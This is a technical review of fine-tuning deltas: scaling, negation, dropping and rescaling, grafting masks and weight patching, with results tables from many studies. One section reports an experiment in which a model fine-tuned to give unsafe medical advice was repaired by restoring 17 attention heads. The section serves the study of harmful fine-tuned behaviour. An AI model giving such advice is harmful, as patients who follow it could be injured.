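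| 0 | λ | 50% | No maximum | −100% |
| 1 | 1.5λ − 0.5λ² | 62.5% | 1.5 | −200% |
| 2 | 2λ − λ² | 75% | 1 | −300% |
| 4 | 3λ − 2λ² | 100% | 0.75 | −500% |

With h = 2, training ended at the lowest loss on the line, and half the delta keeps three quarters of the gain. With h = 4, training overshot that minimum, and half the delta gives the same gain as all of it. Negative curvature can arise when two changes work only together, like the two keys of the deposit box. Halving both changes leaves a quarter of their joint effect, while reversing the sign of both leaves the full effect because the two minus signs cancel.

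The approximation can fail over a long distance. Accuracy is also harder to interpret because each answer flips when its margin crosses zero. If an item's margin rises linearly from −2 to 4, the answer becomes correct at λ = 1/3, but if it rises from −5 to 1, the answer stays wrong until λ = 5/6. A steep accuracy curve may therefore reflect where the base model's margins started, even if the delta changes them at a steady rate.

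Extrapolation lowers the loss only if the loss is still falling at λ = 1, and whether it is depends on the evaluation data. In their 2024 preprint, Tang and colleagues multiplied the delta of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct by factors from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Interpolation beat extrapolation on most of the eight benchmarks, but extrapolation helped considerably on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. In two other models, the better direction for the same task sometimes differed.

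### Scaling supervised, reinforcement-learning and distillation deltas

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, compared scaling curves across training methods. They trained two versions of each of five Qwen base models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. One version was trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and the other by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They then used each version as the teacher for a fresh copy of its base model in on-policy distillation, where the copy writes its own solutions and the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on each token.

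The table gives the change in average accuracy from the base, in percentage points, for four of the models at λ = 1. The first number in each cell is for five mathematics benchmarks, and the second is for seven general benchmarks outside the training domain.

| Base model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from supervised | Distilled from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
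| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −2.4 / −1.0 | +5.2 / +1.0 | −3.7 / −0.2 | +6.1 / +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.8 / −4.5 | +6.5 / +0.2 | +2.2 / −2.7 | +6.2 / −0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +14.9 / −2.9 | +10.0 / +0.7 | +8.9 / −2.2 | +10.8 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.0 / −2.8 | +14.1 / +0.8 | +13.0 / −4.1 | +14.2 / +0.8 |

They scaled all these deltas to nine values of λ from 0 to 2. For the supervised deltas and those distilled from them, reducing λ below 1 could restore general accuracy while keeping much of the mathematics gain. In some runs, an intermediate λ beat the full delta (λ = 1) on both measures. For the reinforcement-learning family, general accuracy stayed near the base level even beyond λ = 1, and the values of λ that beat the full delta on both measures were all above 1. Raising λ further often lowered mathematics accuracy and made the supervised family forget more.

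In terms of the expansion, the supervised runs went too far along their lines and the reinforcement-learning runs stopped short. The training recipe may explain part of this. The supervised runs used a learning rate ten times that of the reinforcement-learning runs, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that learning rates and the amount of training affect the best coefficients. Each curve also comes from a single training run, and they identified the best λ on the same benchmarks they used to measure its advantage. Four of the five mathematics tests have only 30 or 40 problems, so some of these advantages could be luck.

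The distilled models also show that very different deltas can produce similar behaviour. When Qwen2.5-7B learned from its reinforcement-learning teacher, the difference between their predictions on mathematics shrank to 1% of its starting value, but the distance between their weights was still 94% of the distance from base to teacher. Two deltas that produce the same skill could therefore have different scaling curves.

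### What negation does to target and control tasks

Negation needs a control task, because moving the weights far enough in almost any direction would damage a model. In *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026) subtracted the deltas of CLIP models fine-tuned on eight image tasks, one at a time, and used ImageNet, a general image-classification benchmark, as the control. They followed Ilharco and colleagues' protocol, in which the experimenter chooses the strength of the subtraction, so the results aren't specific to λ = −1.

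| Model | Target before | Target after | Control before | Control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ordinary fine-tuning | 48.4% | 20.4% | 63.3% | 60.5% |
| ViT-B/32, linearized fine-tuning | 48.4% | 9.3% | 63.3% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/14, ordinary fine-tuning | 65.0% | 18.1% | 75.5% | 72.3% |
| ViT-L/14, linearized fine-tuning | 65.0% | 7.1% | 75.5% | 72.1% |

With ordinary fine-tuning of the smaller model, negating the delta lowered target accuracy by 28.0 points and control accuracy by 2.8, so the delta's direction is fairly specific to its task. Linearized fine-tuning replaces the network during training with a first-order approximation, whose outputs change linearly with the weights. Negating the resulting deltas lowered target accuracy further for the same drop in control accuracy. How selectively negation affects the target task therefore depends on the training method as well as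 the task.

In the same paper, adding all eight ordinary deltas to ViT-B/32 at full strength overshot, giving an average accuracy of 32.0%, below the base model's 48.4%. With the best common scaling coefficient, the same sum reached 73.5%. For linearized fine-tuning, accuracy was 77.4% at full strength and 78.9% with the best coefficient, so the choice of coefficient hardly mattered.

### Why rescaling preserves the expected delta

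Random dropping sets each entry of the delta to zero with probability p, which returns that weight to its base value. If the remaining entries keep their values, an entry δ has an expected value of (1 − p)δ. Dropping half the entries at random is therefore a noisy version of scaling the delta by λ = 0.5. Liao and colleagues' random masks in CLIP also reduced the expected delta in this way.

To preserve the expected delta, the experimenter multiplies every surviving entry by some factor γ. The new expected value is

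p × 0 + (1 − p) × γδ = (1 − p)γδ,

which equals δ when γ = 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, an entry of 0.03 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 0.3 once. For a fixed input, a matrix's output depends linearly on its entries, so its expected output stays the same too. The argument doesn't extend exactly to the whole network, which also applies nonlinear functions.

A single random draw still differs from the expected value. Each entry has variance δ²p/(1 − p), and an output that sums the contributions δⱼxⱼ of many inputs has variance

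[p/(1 − p)] × Σ(δⱼxⱼ)².

If 4,096 equal contributions all have the same sign, the typical error at p = 0.9 is √(9/4,096), or 4.7% of their sum. At p = 0.99, it is 15.5%. When contributions partly cancel, the sum is smaller but the noise stays the same, so the relative error grows.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, named this procedure DARE, for "drop and rescale". They removed 90% of the delta entries from a range of supervised fine-tuned language models with little loss of performance. WizardMath-70B, a mathematics model, still performed well with 99% removed, but its 7B and 13B versions did not. After a 90% drop in the 7B version, the cosine similarity between the new internal vectors and the original ones stayed above 0.95 with rescaling but fell to about 0.68 without it.

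The factor 1/(1 − p) is right only if entries are dropped at random. Yu and colleagues also tried keeping only the largest 30% of entries in their 7B models. Rescaling those entries cut accuracy on GSM8K from 46.7% to 0.4%. They already account for more than 30% of the total change, so multiplying them by 3.3 makes the delta too large.

### When random dropping fails

Deltas with large entries tolerate much less dropping. WizardCoder-Python-13B was fine-tuned from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with extensive further training on code. When Yu and colleagues computed the delta from Llama 2 instead, dropping only 10% of its entries cut the model's HumanEval score from 63.4% to zero. Most of that delta came from the earlier code training, and its entries were often above 0.01, compared with less than 0.0002 for the correct base. An unexpected collapse at a low drop rate is therefore another reason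 to check the base checkpoint.

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DARE the Extreme*, examined these failures and proposed remedies under the name DAREx. For p above one half, they prove that the error in a layer's output stays, with probability at least 1 − γ, below

√{[2p/(1 − p)] × Σ(δⱼxⱼ)² × ln(2/γ)}.

Here γ is the permitted chance of failure, not the rescaling factor. Like the variance, the bound grows with the drop rate and the size of the individual contributions. Preserving the average output is not enough, because the experimenter draws only one mask and has to use the resulting model.

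Their simplest remedy is to multiply the surviving entries by a factor smaller than the standard 1/(1 − p). For a delta with 99% of its entries dropped, the table compares the standard factor, 100, with one tuned on validation data.

| Model and benchmark | Nothing dropped | Standard factor | Tuned factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 56.2 | 4.3 | 49.0 |
| BERT, SST-2 (sentiment) | 90.3 | 51.0 | 85.6 |
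| MetaMath-7B, GSM8K | 65.5 | 0.0 | 34.9 |
| WizardMath-7B, GSM8K | 54.9 | 0.0 | 35.6 |

The best rescaling factors for CoLA and SST-2 were about 56 and 30. With 1% of entries kept, these factors make the expected delta about 56% and 30% of the original, respectively. Using a factor below 100 therefore reduces noise but also shrinks the expected delta. This can work because a scaled-down delta often keeps most of the gain from fine-tuning.

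Deng and colleagues also trained models with a penalty on the size of the delta. With 99% of the delta's entries dropped and the standard factor applied, the penalised BERT models scored 57.2 on CoLA and 88.2 on SST-2, close to their scores with nothing dropped. The skills and the base model were the same as before, so tolerance of dropping must depend heavily on how training encoded the skill in the weights.

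In MetaMath-llema-7B, which has an unusually large delta, DARE failed completely at a drop rate of 30%, but removing the smallest 30% of entries lowered GSM8K accuracy only from 64.5% to 61.0%. So if a model fails when entries are dropped at random, that doesn't mean every entry is necessary.

### Which properties of a delta matter

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Editability of Delta Parameters in Post-Trained Models*, altered deltas in ways that preserved some properties and destroyed others. In the experiments on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct described below, they kept the sign of every entry.

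| Edit to the sizes of the entries | GSM8K | ARC Challenge (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 62.2% |
| Raise to the power 0.5, then restore the mean | 74.7% | 62.5% |
| Raise to the power 1.5, then restore the mean | 75.4% | 62.0% |
| Shuffle among positions | 70.1% | 63.1% |

The exact sizes of the delta's entries barely mattered, and even shuffling the sizes lowered the GSM8K score by only about five points. Replacing them with values from a uniform or normal distribution, or with one constant, gave nearly the same results as long as the mean stayed the same. Changing the mean noticeably hurt performance. The mean was therefore the most important property of the sizes, which fits the evidence from scaling.

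They also reversed the signs of randomly chosen entries. On several image tasks, a ViT-B/32 model kept almost all of its accuracy with 90% of the signs flipped. This sounds as if the direction of the update were irrelevant, but the procedure enlarges the other entries to compensate. If it multiplies a fraction p of the entries by k, it multiplies the rest by

(1 − kp)/(1 − p).

When 90% of the entries have their signs flipped (k = −1), the remaining 10% are multiplied by 19, so the expected delta is unchanged. The experiment shows that a network can average out a lot of noise, including entries with the wrong sign, but it doesn't test what happens when the delta's overall direction changes.

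The same calculation as for dropping gives the amount of noise, which Tang and colleagues call the editing intensity:

I = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − k)².

Setting k = 0 drops the selected entries. Setting k = −1 reverses their signs at full size, which makes (1 − k)² equal to 4 and the intensity four times that of dropping the same share. On GSM8K, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct lost almost no performance when the intensity I was at most 2, the level reached by dropping two thirds of the entries or reversing the signs of one third. At higher intensities, performance fell more on harder problems.

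| Edit, with the other entries rescaled | I | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.8% | 78.4% | 58.6% |
| Drop 50% | 1 | 90.2% | 78.6% | 58.2% |
| Drop 90% | 9 | 85.4% | 66.1% | 46.6% |
| Multiply 90% by −0.5 | 20.25 | 33.3% | 13.2% | 4.3% |

A benchmark of mostly easy questions would make dropping 90% of the delta's entries look nearly harmless. The types of error also changed from the mildest edit to the strongest. The share of wrong answers that came from misunderstanding the problem rose from 24% to 52%, and the share with repetitive or otherwise degenerate text rose from 6% to 17%. Some of the accuracy lost under strong edits therefore comes from general damage to the model.

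If a model still performs well after a random 90% of its delta's entries are dropped and the rest are scaled up, the delta is compressible. This doesn't mean that the update, or even 90% of it, is unimportant, because rescaling keeps the expected delta at full strength, while removing the whole delta returns the model to its base score. Yu and colleagues also conclude that supervised fine-tuning unlocks abilities the base model already had. Their results don't establish this, since a newly learned ability could also be spread across many entries in a compressible form.

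In a 2024 preprint, Tang and colleagues tested whether small changes to the delta can matter. They calculated the product of each entry and the gradient of the loss at that weight, then weakened the entries with a negative product by 10% and strengthened the rest to compensate. This cut GSM8K accuracy to 26.8%, while making the same kind of changes to randomly chosen entries left it at 76.2%. The delta withstands random edits because their effects largely cancel, but a much smaller edit can sharply reduce accuracy if its effects add up.

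### Supervised and reinforcement-learning updates under dropping

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, compared the two training methods using the same learning rate and amount of data. They ran one experiment during training and one after it, and scored models by average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks.

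During training, they discarded a random half of the gradient's entries at every step, which lowered final accuracy by 0.7 points for supervised fine-tuning and 4.2 for reinforcement learning. They drew a new half each time, so nearly every weight still received many updates, and later steps could compensate for what earlier ones missed. The experiment measures how well each method learns from incomplete gradients, but it doesn't test the effect of removing entries from a finished delta.

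The second experiment did remove part of a finished delta. After ordinary training, they dropped up to half of the entries at random.

| Share of entries dropped | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| 10% | 29.6% | Not stated |
| 50% | 28.4% | 29.9% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning makes redundant changes to the weights, while reinforcement learning makes few unnecessary ones. But they did not rescale the surviving entries, so dropping half of them also halved the expected delta. The extra loss for reinforcement learning could come from the smaller delta, the noise from random dropping, or both.

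The smaller dose could account for much of it. If the starting point was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which averages 15.0% in the paper's main comparison, half the delta kept 73% of the gain from reinforcement learning and 94% of the gain from supervised fine-tuning. The 73% is close to the 75% that the quadratic model predicts for a run that ended at its best point, and the 94% suggests some overshoot. The comparison is rough because the model describes loss rather than accuracy, but it agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that supervised deltas often work better at λ below 1. Yuan and colleagues used equal learning rates, so the higher rate in Xu and colleagues' supervised runs is probably not the whole explanation.

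Testing three edited models would separate the effect of shrinking the delta from the effect of the noise added by dropping entries at random. The first model, θ0 + (1 − p)Δ, shrinks the delta without adding noise. The second drops entries with probability p and doesn't rescale the rest, which adds noise and shrinks the delta on average. The third drops the same entries but rescales the rest, which preserves the delta's expected value but adds more noise than the second. If reinforcement learning really spreads its gain less redundantly than supervised fine-tuning, the reinforcement learning model should also lose more under the third edit.

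The size of the changes doesn't show how many weights matter. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the weights much less than supervised fine-tuning in every layer, but total distance doesn't show how many weights moved. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, reinforcement learning worked almost as well when restricted to 1% of the weights or fewer, but the experiment fixed that number in advance, so it doesn't show how many weights change in an unrestricted run. Counting changed weights in a saved model can also mislead, because rounding to BF16 erases the smallest changes.

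If unrestricted reinforcement learning concentrates its effect in few weights, that could help explain why its deltas are sensitive to having entries dropped. Dropping half the entries and rescaling the rest would produce a typical error of 16% with 40 equal contributions, compared with 1.6% with 4,096. A small delta with few important entries can therefore be more sensitive to random dropping than a much larger one.

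## Finding the weights that carry a skill or a fact

Random dropping can't show which weights an ability depends on, so researchers have searched for them at several scales, from single entries of the delta to neurons, attention heads and individual tokens. Some results point to attention and others to the MLPs. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how each study edits the model and scores the result.

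### Grafting with an optimized mask

Grafting, from 2023, is the oldest of these methods. Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 100 million weights, on 13 text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. For each task, they searched for a very small mask m that kept the loss low in the retained model θ0 + m⊙Δ.

Gradient descent can't adjust a mask made only of zeros and ones, so they let each entry take any value in between:

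m = b⊙(1 − σ(S)) + (1 − b)⊙σ(S).

Here b is a starting mask containing the weights that moved furthest during fine-tuning, S holds one trainable number per weight, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At first every σ(S) is close to 0, so m is close to b. Raising a weight's entry in S takes the weight out of the mask if b included it, and puts it in if b did not. The search ran for only 100 steps, which kept the changes to b small. By the chain rule, the loss changes with one entry of the mask at the rate

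∂L/∂mᵢ = δᵢ × ∂L/∂θᵢ,

so the search favours weights that fine-tuning moved in a direction that lowers the loss.

With 4,096 training examples per class, masks with at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) kept over 95% of the tuned model's score on every task. This percentage includes what the model could score without fine-tuning, and guessing alone gets about half of yes-or-no questions right. The table therefore estimates the share of the fine-tuning gain that each mask recovers, using the random-mask control as a stand-in for the base model. A random mask this small should barely change the model, and on QNLI, random masks with 1% and 0.01% of the weights gave the same accuracy.

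| Task | Tuned | Optimized mask | Random mask | Share of tuned score | Estimated recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 77.8 | 100% | 101% |
| AG News (topics) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 65.8 | 98% | 94% |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 50.7 | 96% | 91% |
| QQP (are two questions the same?) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 51.6 | 96% | 88% |

Recovery is still high, but a random mask this small is an easy control to beat because it keeps almost none of the delta. Panigrahi and colleagues also tried two harder controls. Masks of the weights that moved furthest did much worse than optimized masks of the same size. Masks of the weights to which the base model's predictions were most sensitive scored 65.1% on QNLI, compared with 84.7% for optimized masks. The formula above multiplies a weight's movement by the loss's sensitivity to that weight, and apparently neither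 factor is enough alone.

Whether a small mask works depends on how the model learned the task, so the same skill can evidently sit in few weights or in many. The results above come from plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, models tuned on a single task had no sparse grafts that performed well. Adding a small penalty on the total movement of the weights restored them, much as a penalty made deltas tolerate far more dropping in Deng and colleagues' BERT experiments. Training on eight tasks at once also restored them, even without the penalty.

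In a model tuned on eight tasks at once, the masks for different tasks hardly overlapped. Each mask mostly helped its own task and closely related ones. Combining the masks for a group of tasks kept around 70% of the gain on that group and did little for the other tasks. The masks seem to capture something specific to each task, since a general improvement at classification would have helped on all of them.

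### Why an optimized mask is weaker evidence of location

Optimizing a mask is a form of training. If a delta were pure noise, about half of its entries would still, by chance, point in a direction that lowers the loss, and a search could keep those and discard the rest. The resulting model would get better at the task even though the delta contained no skill. Tang and colleagues' targeted edits, which used the same product of delta and gradient, suggest that this kind of selection can be powerful.

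A mask could in principle memorize its training set, because recording which 8,500 of 85 million weights it contains takes about 125,000 bits, while the labels of the 8,192 QNLI training examples take only 8,192 bits. Panigrahi and colleagues' masks do not seem to have done so, because accuracy on training and test items differed by only about one point. They also report that masks fitted to different training sets for the same task overlapped heavily.

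Good accuracy on new items doesn't establish where the tuned model keeps the skill. The mask may have combined changes into a solution that the tuned model never uses, or selected one of several redundant sets of weights. A mask fixed in advance, such as all the VO weights, avoids the first problem because nobody picked its entries to raise the score. A useful control for grafting would be to run the same search on a shuffled delta or an unrelated task's delta, and count only the improvement beyond what the control achieves. Grafting is also only a retention test. Reverting the 8,500 weights in the tuned model would show whether it needs those changes.

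A mask is more convincing when it works on changes it was not fitted to. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Kholmovaia, Youssef and colleagues studied ROME and MEMIT, which overwrite individual facts in a model by changing its MLP weights. They trained a single mask over the edited weights to undo the edits. It reversed 80% of the edits in its training set and over 70% in a separate test set. Each edit changes the weights differently, so the test result suggests that the edits depend on a common subset of weights.

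### How Weight Patching scores one head or neuron

A mask over single weights is hard to interpret even when it is right, because a lone weight has no clear function. Weight Patching, which Sun and colleagues published in April 2026, works with whole attention heads and MLP neurons. It copies them one at a time from an instruction-tuned model into its base and measures how much of an internal signal returns. Sun and colleagues used six kinds of instruction from IFEval, such as avoiding commas or answering entirely in capital letters. The procedure has four steps:

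1. Run the tuned model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they include the instruction. At each layer, subtract one residual-stream vector from the other at a fixed position, and average the differences over all pairs. This gives one candidate direction per layer.
2. Add each candidate to the base model's activations and measure how well the model then follows the instruction. Keep the direction v from the layer where this works best.
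3. Define the score F(M, x) of a model M on a prompt x as the similarity between v and the model's own residual-stream vector at that layer.
4. Replace one head or neuron in the base model with its tuned version, run the same prompt, and calculate how much of the gap between the base and tuned scores it closes.

Averaged over prompts, the result for a component c is

E(c) = mean of [F(base with tuned c, x) − F(base, x)] / [F(tuned, x) − F(base, x)].

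If the similarity is 0.20 in the base model, 0.70 in the tuned model and 0.25 after the replacement, the component restores 10% of the signal. This is the recovery formula with an internal score in place of a benchmark score. The internal score has an advantage over a benchmark because swapping one neuron can shift a similarity slightly but would rarely change an answer.

The disadvantage is that the score measures only what the chosen direction captures. Sun and colleagues left out the remaining IFEval tasks because the directions for them were too weak to analyze reliably, so the results describe instructions that a single direction represents well. The formula also divides separately for each prompt, so prompts on which the base and tuned models barely differ can have an outsized effect on the average, much like benchmarks with a tiny gain.

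### Replacing the exact test with a gradient

Testing every neuron exactly requires a separate edited model for each one. The faster method estimates the change in score from the gradient at the base weights:

F(base with tuned c, x) − F(base, x) ≈ Σ δₚ × ∂F/∂θₚ,

where the sum runs over all weights p in the component. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every component at once. The terms have the same form as the gradient of a grafting mask, with the internal score in place of the task loss.

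The estimate misses changes that have an effect only in combination. Suppose a neuron contributes g × w to the score, where g is how strongly it responds and w is how strongly that response affects the score, and fine-tuning raises both from 0 to 1. The score rises by 1, but the estimate is 0 because raising either g or w alone from the base weights leaves the product at 0.

Sun and colleagues compared the two methods' lists of top components in three Llama models. The table gives the share of components that appear on both lists, averaged over the six tasks, along with the computing time on three consumer graphics cards.

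| Model | Top 20 heads shared | Top 1,000 neurons shared | Exact neuron test | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

Two random lists of 1,000 neurons from models this large would share fewer than ten, so the estimate is very useful for shortlisting neurons. But in the 13B model it misses about half of the neurons that the exact test ranks highest. Exact replacement can remove false positives from the shortlist, but it can't recover the neurons the estimate missed.

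### What Weight Patching found about instructions

Sun and colleagues also ran activation patching with the same models, prompts and internal score. This method copies a component's output from the tuned model into the base model, whereas Weight Patching copies the component's tuned weights. The two methods identified largely different components. On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching tended to identify attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while Weight Patching tended to identify MLP neurons in the early layers.

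Editing components in groups gave similar results. Knocking out a few of the heads that activation patching ranked highest sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Knocking out the early neurons that Weight Patching ranked highest reduced performance further, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons carry the changes that let the model register an instruction, middle-layer heads gather and route the signal, and later neurons turn it into output. The critical heads in the tuned model also attended to the instruction's tokens far more than the matching heads in the base model did.

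No single early neuron accounted for the behaviour, but removing a relatively small set of them could make it collapse abruptly. The effects of later neurons were more additive. Ranking neurons by testing them one at a time is therefore likely to be less reliable for the early ones, because each one's effect depends on how many of the others are present.

The overlap between two lists of neurons supports this account less strongly than it seems to. Sun and colleagues took the 20 top heads in the activation ranking and traced which neurons' weight changes supplied the signal each head needed. In the 3B model, the neurons traced from the best-matching head overlapped with Weight Patching's own list by 54% on average, and the mean over all 20 heads was 35%. Some of this overlap follows from a shared formula, because the tracing defines what a head needs by the gradient of the same internal score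 and then ranks neurons by delta times gradient.

Like any retention test, this one favours components that work alone. The base model's heads may pass along some of the signal from a tuned early neuron, but a tuned head copied without that neuron receives no signal and scores zero. Reverting the same heads in the tuned model would show whether that model depends on them.

To check practical value, Sun and colleagues restored only the top 5% of heads and neurons in base models. This recovered a substantial part of instruction-following performance, and the selections from Weight Patching consistently beat those from activation patching. Sun and colleagues also used the scores to merge a coding model with an instruction-following one, taking more of each component's delta from the model where it scored higher. The merged model reached 54.0% on IFEval, against 40.3% for a plain average of the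 two deltas. The scores clearly contain useful information, but a merge with the scores shuffled among components would show how much of the benefit comes from weighting the right components.

### Switching weights from one token to the next

Grafting and Weight Patching use the same hybrid weights for the whole prompt. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) lets the choice between base and tuned weights change at every token. It appeared at ICLR in 2026 and is the later version of the paper introduced earlier as *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*.

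The method relies on the way language models read a prompt. At each token, every attention layer computes a key and a value, and later tokens can draw on both. The software normally stores them in a cache, so the model doesn't have to process the token again. This makes it possible to process each token with different weights:

```
cache = empty
for t, token in enumerate(prompt):
    for each component c:
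        weights[c] = tuned[c] if mask[c][t] else base[c]
    output, keys, values = run(weights, token, cache)
    add keys and values to cache
return output
```

If the model processes an actor's name with the tuned weights, the resulting keys and values stay in the cache, and later tokens can attend to them even if the model processes those tokens with the base weights.

Nief and colleagues trained four small models, with 1.2 to 2.8 billion weights, on invented records for 1,000 films with real actors in their casts. They wrote up each record in five article templates and five question-and-answer templates. They then tested the models on completing sentences such as "Zendaya starred in a movie with", and counted an answer as correct if the first token of the right name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

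| Where the model used tuned weights | Result |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Nearly the accuracy of the fully tuned model |
| Every other token | Near zero, like the base model |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma, much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| Every token except the last | Near zero in three models, much higher in GPT-2 XL |

The first two rows use the same mask, the first for retention and the second for reversion, and their results agree. The tuned weights at those two places are nearly sufficient on their own, and the other tuned weights have almost no effect without them. The interaction in the earlier formula is therefore close to zero, very different from the CLIP results.

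Nief and colleagues describe two routes to the answer. In "enrichment", the model adds the new fact to its internal representation of the actor while processing the name. In "recall", it retrieves the fact at the last token, before answering. Gemma could often recall a co-star even when it had processed the actor's name with base weights. GPT-2 XL relied more on enrichment and could often answer with base weights at the last token.

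These results show at which tokens the tuned weights matter, but not where in the network those weights are. The same matrices process every token, so finding which of them matter at a given token also requires a mask over components.

For that experiment, Nief and colleagues used the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained only on sentences that name actor A before actor B often can't produce A when given B. They trained one model on both orders and another on only one order. The second model had learned the style of the sentences and the kind of answer required, but not the facts in the tested direction. Copying weights from the first model into the second at the last token therefore isolated the contribution of the facts.

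In Gemma and Llama, copying the output projection and MLP together worked nearly as well as copying the whole attention block and MLP. Copying them in only the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the performance. Copying only the MLP lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. A further experiment, which started from the base model, showed that recall also needed tuned attention at both the actor's name and the last token. That attention could come from the model that had never learned the facts in the tested direction. So attention learned how to do the task, while the output projection and the late MLPs supplied the particular name.

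The position results were similar for invented actors and for real films with shuffled casts. They were also similar when the last token was neither a preposition nor a word for the relationship. They held for Gemma after training on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, although each route alone was weaker. The experiments tested only simple, one-step facts in small models, and the results have no error bars. Some hybrids put most of their probability on common words such as "the". Nief and colleagues suspect that mixing weights made these models' predictions uncertain, so some low scores may reflect a mismatch between base and tuned weights rather than missing knowledge.

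### Repairing bad medical advice with 17 heads

In an exploratory experiment from 2026, attention seems to be central to a very different behaviour, giving bad medical advice. A researcher took a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned this behaviour from a narrow LoRA fine-tuning and looked for the smallest set of parts to restore from the original model. The candidates were 784 attention heads and 224 slices of the MLPs. The researcher used multiple-choice medical questions to score each of the 200 parts that the adapter had changed most, then added the promising ones to the set one by one, keeping a part only if the medical score improved and a science score did not fall too far.

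The search ended with 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19, and no MLP slices. A language model then graded written answers to 36 new questions without being told which condition each answer came from.

| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Tuned on bad advice | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Tuned, with 17 heads restored | 27 | 8 | 1 |

Accuracy on easy science questions stayed at 100%, so the repair did not come from breaking the model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researcher loosened the limit on how much the science score could change, and the same method then raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30. The original model gave 24.

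The experiment used activation patching, which changed the heads' outputs but not their weights. As the tuned model answered, the original model ran on the same text, and its outputs for the 17 heads replaced the tuned model's. This can repair a behaviour caused elsewhere in the model. The write-up describes the fine-tuning as a LoRA on the MLPs' output matrices. If nothing else changed, the 17 heads have the same weights in both models, and reverting those weights would do nothing. The heads would matter because they pass on the altered MLPs' output. But the write-up also ranks heads by how much the adapter changed them, which is inconsistent with that description. Even by that ranking, the most heavily changed parts did not have the largest effect on behaviour.

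The failed transfer from the tuned model into the original used a single direction, calculated from the average difference between the two models' internal states. The researcher did not copy the 17 heads' outputs. The table shows the results on 15 questions.

| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Tuned, direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Original | 14 | 1 | 0 |
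| Original, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Original, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Removing the direction produced five more safe answers and adding it produced five fewer, so the effect on safe answers was symmetrical. Unsafe answers, however, fell by seven after removal but rose by only two after addition, and adding a random direction raised them by one. With 15 questions and one training run for each model, this is weak evidence that the behaviour is easier to remove than to install. The obvious missing test is copying the heads in the reverse direction, and the researcher says the result could overturn the explanation.

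Adding the direction lowered the original model's multiple-choice margin in favour of safe answers from 25.1 to −0.2, while adding a random direction lowered it only to 19.9. Someone relying on this score alone would wrongly conclude that the model had fully acquired the bad behaviour, when most of its written answers were still safe.

### Comparing the evidence on attention and MLPs

The table sets these studies beside the CLIP experiments and the output-projection hypothesis.

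| Study | What the model learned | Edit | Score | Parts that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panigrahi and colleagues | Text classification | Retain an optimized set of weights | Accuracy | Value weights, first MLP matrix, normalization |
| Liao and colleagues | Image classification | Retain or revert whole groups | Accuracy, loss, margin | MLPs most, VO also substantial |
| Shao and Wu | Mathematical reasoning | Retain one type of module | Problems solved | Output projection |
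| Sun and colleagues | Following instructions | Retain one head or neuron | Similarity to an internal direction | Early MLP neurons |
| Nief and colleagues | New facts | Retain parts at chosen tokens | Correct name in the top five | Output projection and late MLPs, with attention suited to the task |
| The 17-head repair | Bad medical advice | Replace activations | Multiple choice, then written answers | Middle-layer heads |

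Much of the difference between these findings comes from the type of edit. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, so an instruction at the start of a prompt can affect the answer only through attention heads. Editing activations will therefore tend to find those heads, wherever the changed weights are. The cleanest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who kept the models, prompts and score the same and changed only the edit. The top-ranked parts shifted from middle-layer heads to early neurons. The 17-head repair fits the same pattern, so it doesn't conflict with evidence that the changed weights are in the MLPs.

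Deleting a part also differs from returning it to its base weights. Nief and colleagues note that an earlier study of factual recall found that blocking attention did more harm than blocking the MLPs. Blocking attention cuts off the flow of information, whereas attention with its base weights still carries it. The blocking experiment can therefore show that recall depends on attention, but not that learning the new fact changed attention's weights.

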